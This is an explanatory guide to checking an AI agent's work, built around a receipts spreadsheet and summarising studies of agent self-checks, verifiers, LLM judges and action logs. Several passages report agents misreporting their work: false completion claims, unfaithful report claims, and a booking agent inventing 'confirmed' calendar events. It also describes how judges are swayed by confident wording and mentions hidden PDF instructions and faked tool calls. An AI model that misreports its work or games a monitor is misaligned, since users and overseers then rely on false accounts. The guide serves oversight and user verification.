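In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how well ten agents checked their own work on command-line tasks. To find out whether a solution was right before the agent began to check it, they rebuilt the computer's state at the first point in each run where the agent had a complete solution, then ran the official test on it. The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases but detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and they repaired about half of those.

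When an agent's own check found an error, there was one 92.65% of the time, but when it found none, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. So if the agent reports a mistake in the receipts, the mistake is worth looking into, but a report that everything is correct deserves much less weight.

The 51.52% is low partly because many of the first solutions were wrong. If 90% had been right and the agents had detected errors at the same rate, a clean result would have raised the chance of a correct solution only from 90% to about 95%.

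A challenge from the user can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a long reply on science questions, Qwen3-4B corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers and abandoned 3.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy, initially 85.9%, rose by 3.9 percentage points.

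The challenge improves accuracy only when the initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B on these questions, that threshold is about 93%.

A spreadsheet with 12 wrong rows out of 240 is 95% correct, which is above that limit. If an agent reconsidered every row at these rates, it would repair about six rows and spoil about eight. On Lee's broader exam questions, the model abandoned 13.6% of its right answers, which would mean about 31 spoiled rows. These were small models that couldn't reopen a scan, so an actual agent would probably do better. But the calculation shows why a vague challenge is risky when most of the work is already right.

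An apology isn't evidence of an error either. Another model in Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B, began about 80% of its replies on the exam questions by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

It helps to ask a model to look for errors in its work rather than to confirm that the work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that their own finished programming tasks were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average of 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. Across three models, reviewers were at least 70% confident in 72% of the failed solutions, but in only 45% when told to look for bugs. However, GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

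For the receipts, the user could write: "Find the ten rows most likely to be wrong, open their scans again, and tell me what you see." The user can then look at the same ten scans. Even if all ten rows are correct, the other 230 could still contain errors.

Asking an AI to review its work repeatedly in the same conversation seems to be a waste of time. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. A single review in the original session found 28.3% of them, a second review in that session found 22.7%, and a review in a new session that saw only the finished piece found 27.1%. These differences are uncertain because the study was small and Song had to exclude one run with unreliable records. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

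One possible reason is that models are worse at noticing mistakes in their own text than in text from others. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in their own output and in text that appeared to come from someone else. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the other text. Song notes that the tests covered models without trained reasoning, so newer agents may have less of this problem.

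### How many rows to check

After the quick checks, the user has to compare some rows with their scans. A random sample can show fairly reliably whether errors are common. Suppose the spreadsheet has *N* rows, of which *k* are wrong, and the user checks *n* of them at random. The chance of missing every error is:

C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The bottom of the fraction is the number of possible samples, and the top is the number of those that contain only correct rows. For 240 rows with 12 errors and a sample of 30, the Excel formula =COMBIN(228,30)/COMBIN(240,30) gives about 19%.

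| Rows checked | Chance of missing every error: 12 wrong rows | 3 wrong rows | 1 wrong row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 88% | 96% |
| 30 | 19% | 67% | 87.5% |
| 52 | 4.9% | 48% | 78% |
| 120 | 0.02% | 12% | 50% |

If 12 of the 240 rows are wrong, checking 52 at random brings the risk of missing all 12 to just under 5%. With only one wrong row, the user would have to check 228 to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%.

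Sampling is therefore unlikely to catch errors that are rare but expensive. If one hotel bill of 480.00 was entered as 4,800.00, a sample of 30 would miss it seven times out of eight. The user should look for such errors directly by sorting the rows. Sorting by amount puts the 4,800.00 near the top, and would put a bill entered as 4.80 near the bottom. Sorting by date reveals purchases from the wrong year. The user can then check the twenty largest amounts and every row the agent marked as uncertain against their scans, and draw the random sample from the rest.

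The sample has to be random for the formula to hold. The first 30 rows won't work, because errors often come in groups. One subagent may have misread its whole batch, or the agent may have stopped applying a date rule halfway through. The agent shouldn't choose the sample. In a spreadsheet, the user can fill an empty column with =RAND(), sort by it and take the first 52 rows.

The formula also holds only if the user recognizes every wrong row in the sample. If they notice only 80% of them, the risk with 52 rows and 12 errors rises from about 5% to about 10%. People tend to check what is easiest to check. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three studies, nine of the twelve participants checked the agent's calculations, and people often missed errors elsewhere in the same task. With receipts, it helps to compare the date, vendor, amount and category in the same order every time,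 and read the scan before the row.

A user who finds an error should look for its cause. If the agent swapped the day and month for one receipt in the sample, the user should check every receipt from that vendor or country. Three wrong rows in a random sample of 30 suggest about 24 in the whole spreadsheet, and with that many it's better to have the agent correct the method and redo the work than to repair the rows one at a time.

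### Tracing in both directions

Checking a row against its scan can show that the amount is wrong or that no such receipt exists. To find a purchase that the agent left out, the user has to start with a scan and look for its row, because a missing purchase has no row to check.

Auditors make the same distinction. AS 1105, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, separates "existence or occurrence" from "completeness". To test whether recorded purchases happened, an auditor starts with the records and looks for the documents behind them. To test whether the records are complete, the auditor starts with the documents and checks that each purchase was recorded.

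The 30 scans for the second direction should come from the backup or the user's own list of the original files, because a list the agent made may be missing files it overlooked. A scan without its own row should be in Duplicates, and the scan it duplicates should have a row.

The row count already reveals most omissions in this job. Tracing forward is still useful because the count would still be 240 if, for instance, the agent skipped one receipt and entered another twice.

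### Other kinds of output

Every claim in a summary of documents should come with a document name and page number, so that the user can check it against the page. Exact quotations are even better, because the user can search for them. This matters because an agent may describe what a document of that kind usually contains rather than what this one says. When Smyth and colleagues had a model review a faulty proof, the reports that approved the proof stated that every step was justified, even though the faulty step had no justification and all the others did. A reader could have noticed this without understanding the mathematics. To look for omissions, the user can read a few of the documents and check whether the summary leaves out anything important.

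A link may not be enough to check an answer that an agent found on the web, because the page can open without the filters or search terms the agent used. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web-agent runs and found that the agents took about twelve steps per task, of which only about three mattered for checking the answer. The user should ask for the pages from those steps and the settings on them. In one of the study's tasks, the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, which was obvious from the search box but not from the address it returned.

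For an edited text, Word's Compare function marks every difference between the original and the edited file. This is safer than relying on the agent's tracked changes, since it may have made some edits with tracking switched off. If the task was to update page numbers, any other marked change is suspicious. Names, amounts, dates and the word "not" need extra attention, because a small edit to one of them can change or reverse the meaning of a sentence.

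A spreadsheet can show the correct total even if the formula behind it is faulty. In Excel, pressing Ctrl and the grave accent key (`) shows the formulas instead of the values. If the amounts are in rows 2 to 241 of column D, the total should be =SUM(D2:D241) or an equivalent formula. A formula that stops at row 238 leaves out three purchases, and a typed number won't change when the user corrects an amount. Excel's SUM also ignores amounts in the range that are stored as text, even though they look like ordinary numbers. The user can quickly test the total by adding 1,000 to one of the amounts, checking whether the total rises by 1,000, and undoing the change.

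**A message or booking.** The user can't take back an email once the recipient has read it, so the check has to happen before it's sent. It's best to have the agent save a draft, so the user can check the recipient and open the attachment from the draft itself. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to send a new employee a welcome email with the company handbook attached. The agent reported success, but the model judging the run marked the requirement as unmet.

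In the same study, an agent that was booking flights clicked on a page and reported that it could see the reservation details, although it hadn't taken the snapshot it needed to see them. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers and the status "confirmed". Anyone who later looked at the calendar would have thought the flights were booked. The airline's own system or confirmation email is therefore a more reliable place to check a booking. Anthropic says users remain responsible for messages Claude sends and purchases it makes on their behalf.

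### Asking for output that is easy to check

Most of these checks go faster if the agent provides the right information with the result. For the receipts, the user could add this to the request:

> For each row, give the original file name and the receipt number or the time printed on the receipt. Write "unclear" for anything you can't read. On a second sheet, list every original file name and mark it as entered, duplicate or skipped, with a reason if skipped. Calculate the total with a formula. Before you tell me you're finished, count the rows and files and give me both numbers.

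The file name lets the user go straight from a row to its scan. The receipt number is some evidence that the agent read the scan, because an agent can list 250 file names without opening any files but can't know what is printed on a receipt it hasn't read. The agent could still invent a number, which the user would discover by opening the scan.

The second sheet lists the files the agent read and the files it skipped. It should show 240 files entered, ten duplicates and none skipped, and the file names should match the user's own list. The user couldn't make this comparison if the agent had only written "I reviewed all the receipts".

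Some evidence suggests that agents' claims of completion are more reliable when the agents must check their work first. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that created three-dimensional designs. When they worked in a single pass, they claimed to be finished in 153 of 156 attempts, and 64.1% of those claims were correct. When they had to measure the design before claiming to be finished, 96.0% of their claims were correct, and failures presented as finished work fell from 22 to 5. They also claimed completion less often, in about 81% of attempts, so some of the improvement came from not claiming success when the design's measurements were wrong.

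Software can measure a design's dimensions exactly, but a receipt has no such dimensions. The closest equivalent is counting the rows and files. The agent can get those counts right and still misread every amount, so the user has to check the sample by hand.

### Whether checking is worth the time

Research on how long people take to check an agent's work mostly covers short web tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 14 people each checked eight answers from a web agent, half of them wrong. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 168 seconds with ordinary source links and a log of the agent's actions, and 130 seconds with a display of the relevant pages.

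Neither display made checking reliable. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 60.7% of cases with the links and 67.9% with the new display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the links, some people went straight to a browser and did the task themselves, so the agent saved them no work.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured similar times in their last study. The average was 233 seconds with the ordinary display and 221 with the improved one.

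These times are long for a small task. Suppose a question takes five minutes to answer by hand. Typing the request takes 30 seconds, and checking the answer takes 168 seconds. If one answer in three is wrong and the user then has to answer the question by hand, that adds 100 seconds on average. The total is 298 seconds, so using the agent saves almost no time.

Using an agent is more worthwhile for the receipts job, which would take more than four hours by hand. The checks in the table at the start take about 55 minutes. Even with ten minutes for the request and an hour for corrections, the user saves about two hours. This is because the work is repetitive, and a count or a fingerprint comparison takes about as long for 250 files as for 25.

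At 20 seconds each, checking all 240 rows would take about 80 minutes, only about an hour more than checking 52. That may be worth it for a tax return or a large claim, where a single error could be costly. For a folder of old downloads, a file count and a quick look are probably enough.

The early check on the first ten receipts adds little to this time. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people spent 32 of an average 247 seconds confirming the agent's work and 22 seconds working out what had gone wrong. The agent's work took up most of the rest. Each confirmation was 38% shorter when the agent stopped partway, because people had to consider only the latest steps.

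If the job repeats every month, the user can reuse the request, the formulas and the list of checks. But correct results one month are weak evidence that the next month's will be correct, because a new vendor may print its dates differently. Cowork can run tasks on a schedule while the user is away, and Anthropic recommends reviewing the results after each run. Anthropic also advises against scheduling tasks that send messages or make purchases, since nobody would be there to check them first.

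## Having software or another model check the work

For a job that repeats every month, it makes sense to have software do some of the checking too. A verifier is a program or a second model that checks whether the agent did the task correctly. The errors it can catch depend mostly on the information it receives.

| Verifier | What it sees | What it could catch in the receipts job | What it would miss |
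|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test on the end state | Files, folders and databases after the job | A missing scan | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Model that judges screenshots | Images of the screen, often with the agent's actions and messages | An online expense form that the agent filled in but never submitted | Changes to files that never appeared on the screen |
| Model that compares the final report with the action log | The agent's claims and its tool calls | "I read all 250 receipts", when the log shows 231 | A misread amount that the agent reported just as it read it |

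A verifier can wrongly pass a failed job or wrongly reject a good one. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that a false pass is worse, since a false rejection usually means only a retry. With the receipts, a false rejection makes the user open a few scans, while a false pass leads them to submit an incorrect claim.

### Fixed tests on the finished files

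A fixed test doesn't use the agent's closing message, so confident wording there can't affect the result. But somebody has to write a test for every task, and tests that depend on a program's interface can break when the interface changes.

For the receipts, a short script could count the files, compare the fingerprints and check the total against the card statement. Any current chatbot can write this script, and the user can run it again next month with new numbers.

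The checking script is best written in a new conversation, from the user's own description of the job. If the agent that sorted the receipts also writes the script, it may repeat its own mistake and check for twelve duplicates because it found twelve. The user should also try the script on a copy of the folder with one scan removed. If the script doesn't report a problem, it can't be relied on to check the real folder.

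Judgments, such as whether a summary of 250 letters leaves out the important one, still need a person or another model.

### Judging from the last screenshot

Sumyk and Kosovan's *Are We Done Yet?* (2026; first appeared November 2025) tried the simplest version, giving a model the task and a screenshot of the final screen and asking whether the agent had finished. The 1,260 tasks covered 42 built-in Mac applications and ranged from opening the calendar to filtering the App Store for free apps.

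Five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the work of three agents and were right 52% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their judgments were still useful as feedback. When a judge considered a task unfinished, the agent received the judge's explanation and tried once more, and the agents' success rates rose by an average of 27% relative to their initial rates.

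The main weakness of relying on a single screenshot is that it shows only what is on the screen, and a better model wouldn't fix that. The last screenshot of the receipts job might show a tidy spreadsheet even though ten scans were overwritten and are now missing from a folder that isn't open.

### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a much more thorough design for web tasks, which they call the Universal Verifier. It works roughly like this:

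1. A model writes a rubric for the task, which is a list of separate criteria with points for each.
2. The verifier rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion, and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. It scores the criteria from the agent's text alone, then again with the screenshots.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody asked for.
5. The verifier gives a process score and an outcome verdict.

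The model writes the rubric before it sees what the agent did. In early versions, it wrote the rubric and scored the agent in a single request, and it tended to invent criteria that suited the agent's behavior. Rubrics can also include requirements the user never set. For a task about finding a concert and the artists' songs, an early rubric required ticket information. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement to better rubrics.

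Scoring twice helps expose invented details. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. When the screenshot and the agent's text conflict like this, the screenshot overrides the text.

The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Suppose the agent finds the right expense form, but the site demands a password it doesn't have, and it reports this. It can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome, because the user has no expense claim. The outcome is the measure for someone who only wants the result, while the process score is more useful for deciding whether to try the same agent again.

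Side effects need a separate check because a rubric can't list everything that might go wrong. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. It could have done this and still passed every item on a sensible rubric.

All this takes many requests to a model. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

### How often it is wrong

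Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two earlier ones, the WebVoyager benchmark's verifier and WebJudge. Their own experts labeled 140 runs, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labeled another 106. The table gives the error rates for the outcome verdict.

| Verifier and model | Failed runs passed, internal set | Failed runs passed, Browserbase set | Good runs rejected, internal set | Good runs rejected, Browserbase set |
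|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

With a newer model, the earlier verifiers passed far fewer failed runs but rejected more good ones, so most of the Universal Verifier's advantage seems to come from its design. It still rejects nearly a third of good runs. The researchers appear to have tuned it on their internal set, so the Browserbase figures are the better guide.

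The verifier's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64 on the internal set and 0.58 on the Browserbase set, where two human annotators scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with each other. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

That is about as good as anyone could ask, but the annotators weren't entirely independent of the verifier. The kappa between their judgments and its verdicts rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after they read its reasoning. They changed 34 judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. At least some of these changes were clearly right. For example, one annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest used Porsche because the agent set all the filters correctly, then saw that the results included a cheaper car. But annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation, and the study can't separate deference from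 real corrections.

In a larger test from July 2026, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 human-labeled runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. The models received the agent's text and actions, along with the last five screenshots. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 especially hard runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. About 70% of those runs had failed, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have done about as well.

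Across all the judges, wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar overall error rate on phone tasks, where judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs.

Sun and colleagues consider the best judges too expensive for training new agents, which takes millions of verdicts. Judging the whole set with Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents per run. A person checking one expense claim a month can afford that.

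### Checking the report claim by claim

A model can also check the final report. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the coding reports they sampled, and they built FaithDetector to find such claims. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the log of the work that preceded it. It splits the report into checkable claims, looks for records relevant to each one, and returns a judgment with the relevant excerpts and a reason. Yang and colleagues gave it a list of typical problems to look for, such as evidence that belongs to a different file.

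For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They ran both methods on 419 reports and could score 2,356 claims from 409 of them.

The headline result is a macro-F1 of 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the plain question. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of false or unsupported claims that set off an alarm:

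F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector's precision was 90.93% and its recall 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so it weights both kinds of claim equally even though most claims are faithful. A detector that never flagged a claim as unfaithful would be right about four times out of five, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

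Judging by the published rates, about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 63 and raised about 42 false alarms. A model asked the plain question missed about 195 and raised 78 false alarms. So someone who gives a current model the report and the full log and simply asks it to check can expect it to find about six in ten unfaithful claims, at least in coding.

FaithDetector, for example, flagged a report that described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the code had a "Load more" button. In one false alarm, it was too cautious and rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

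The 93% figure may not hold elsewhere. All the reports came from programming sessions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector can also check a claim only against the log, so it would miss an amount the agent misread.

### Links from each claim to its evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that leaves the judgment to the user but is meant to make it quicker. The system records an agent's session as a graph, with links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In the receipts job, a user could start from the total in the final report and follow a "supports" link to the spreadsheet, then follow other links to the script that produced it and the scans that the script used. If three scans had no link to the script, the user would know to check those three.

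The records come straight from the log, but a model groups and links them. It can miss links or get them wrong, so the interface lets the user open the original record behind each link.

The test was two case studies in Codex. In one, the agent added a function to a software library and reported a single passing test run. The graph showed two rounds of testing, the first for the main behavior and the second for a case the agent had considered only later. The agent's report had left out this useful detail. But two examples can't show how often the links are right or whether they help people find more errors. As the experiments with other displays showed, a clearer view of an agent's work can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

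### What a "pass" is worth

Even when a verifier's error rates are known, the chance that a job it passes is good depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of good jobs and 20% of bad ones. These rates and the success rates in the table are invented.

| Out of 1,000 jobs | Easy task, 80% done correctly | Hard task, 30% done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Good jobs that pass | 760 | 285 |
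| Bad jobs that pass | 40 | 140 |
| All jobs that pass | 800 | 425 |
| Share of passed jobs that are wrong | 5% | 33% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns. The hard task produces more bad jobs for it to miss, so a third of the jobs it passes are wrong. Its rejections are more reliable on the hard task, where 97% are correct, compared with about 80% on the easy one.

The two sets in Rosset and colleagues' study illustrate this. Their published figures imply that the agent succeeded in nearly 60% of the internal runs, and that about 99% of the Universal Verifier's passes on those runs were correct. On the Browserbase set, the agent succeeded in about 17% of runs, and a little over 60% of the passes were correct. The false-pass rate was also higher on that set, but most of the drop comes from the agent failing more often. With the WebVoyager verifier and GPT-4o, about one pass in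 five was correct.

Agents make mistakes on most long tasks, so a pass from the checker is least reliable on the jobs people would most like to avoid checking. On the invented hard task, a pass still raises the chance that the job is right from 30% to 67%. That justifies checking a smaller sample by hand, but not skipping the manual check.

### When the verifier makes the same mistake

A second verifier would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If both had the same invented error rates, only about 9% of the hard jobs that passed both would be wrong.

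Judging models tend to misjudge the same runs. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote among the three best judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the runs, but a vote doesn't reveal which one.

One likely reason is that they all rely heavily on what the agent wrote. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts and actions from the input, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. A judge that mostly reads the agent's account can easily accept a failed run that ends with a claim of success.

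*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found the same weakness in customer-service conversations. Judges rated runs as more complete when they contained phrases such as "successfully", regardless of what had happened. They never scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Telling the judges to work through a checklist didn't fix this, nor did hiding everything the agent had written. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

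*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), however, randomly showed or hid the agent's final message when models judged coding work, and found no effect on how often they accepted failed work. Those judges could read the code changes, which may have limited the message's influence. If so, the best protection is to give the judge the finished files without the agent's description of them.

Li also found that judges accepted failed work more often when the coding agent was more capable, presumably because a good agent's mistakes look more like correct solutions. Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier on runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, so the verifier's false-pass rate could be higher with the much stronger agents in today's products.

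Judging models also share a weakness in detecting damage outside the task. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general-purpose models judged 292 web runs. Their F1 scores were 84% to 90% for detecting when an agent was repeating itself, but only 27% to 34% for detecting unintended side effects. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the second range is rough. Even so, a judging model can't be relied on to notice a deleted file, which a fingerprint comparison would catch with certainty.

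The verifier and the agent can also make the same mistake. Two models may both read a faded 8 as a 3, and an instruction hidden in a PDF can mislead both the verifier and the agent if they both read the file.

A second model can help check the work if it reads the scans itself. The user can give copies to a model from another company, ask for the date and amount on each, and compare the two lists in a spreadsheet. Suppose each model misreads 2% of the amounts, or about five of 240. If their errors were independent, the chance that both misread at least one of the same receipts would be only about one in ten. The real chance is higher because both models are more likely to misread badly printed receipts, so a person still needs to check those. Some users also won't want to send their receipts to a second company.

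### Who can get the action log

Most individual users can't check a report against the complete log because they can't get all of it. Anthropic's pages are the most specific about what is available.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Cowork on these plans stores the conversation history of local sessions on the user's computer and saves cloud sessions to the user's account. Administrators on these plans can also have Cowork send events to a monitoring system of their choice through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such records. The events show which files Claude reads or modifies, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*.

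Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that current versions normally send each tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and whether the user approved it. File paths appear only if an administrator turns on the setting that captures tool details. That setting has no effect on sessions that start on the web or a phone. With the default settings, an employer might see that Claude made 250 successful tool calls, but not that it opened the same receipt twice and skipped another.

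Anthropic offers fuller transcripts through its Compliance API, but only on the Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single record of prompts, responses and tool activity for each session. Its list of captured tool content mentions web and connector calls but not file commands, so the record may not show which scans a script opened. For sessions on employees' own computers, the record covers at most the last 30 days, which will probably be too short for an employee who discovers a problem at tax time.

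A log can also have unintended gaps. Kim and colleagues keep a copy of the full session transcript because the signals that LEDGER receives during a session can miss some tool calls. A check that relies on an incomplete log may report that the agent skipped a file it actually read.

If the agent can write to the folder where the log is stored, a faulty clean-up script could delete the log along with the receipts. The agent could also change the record of its own work, as the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face attack show. Sending each event as it happens to a separate system that the agent can't access protects the log against later changes, but it doesn't help if the events were false or incomplete when they were sent.

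Rosset and colleagues have released their verifier's code, and Sun and colleagues have released two judging models. FaithDetector and LEDGER are research systems built around coding agents. Setting up any of these takes technical skill, and none is a ready-made checker for a folder of receipts.

Someone on a personal plan could ask the agent for a list of the commands it ran and the files it opened, but the model writes that list too, so it can contain the same false claims as the final report. A list made by a script is better evidence if the script records each file's name and fingerprint as it opens the file. The user can read the script to check this, and compare the fingerprints with those of the scans on the backup drive.
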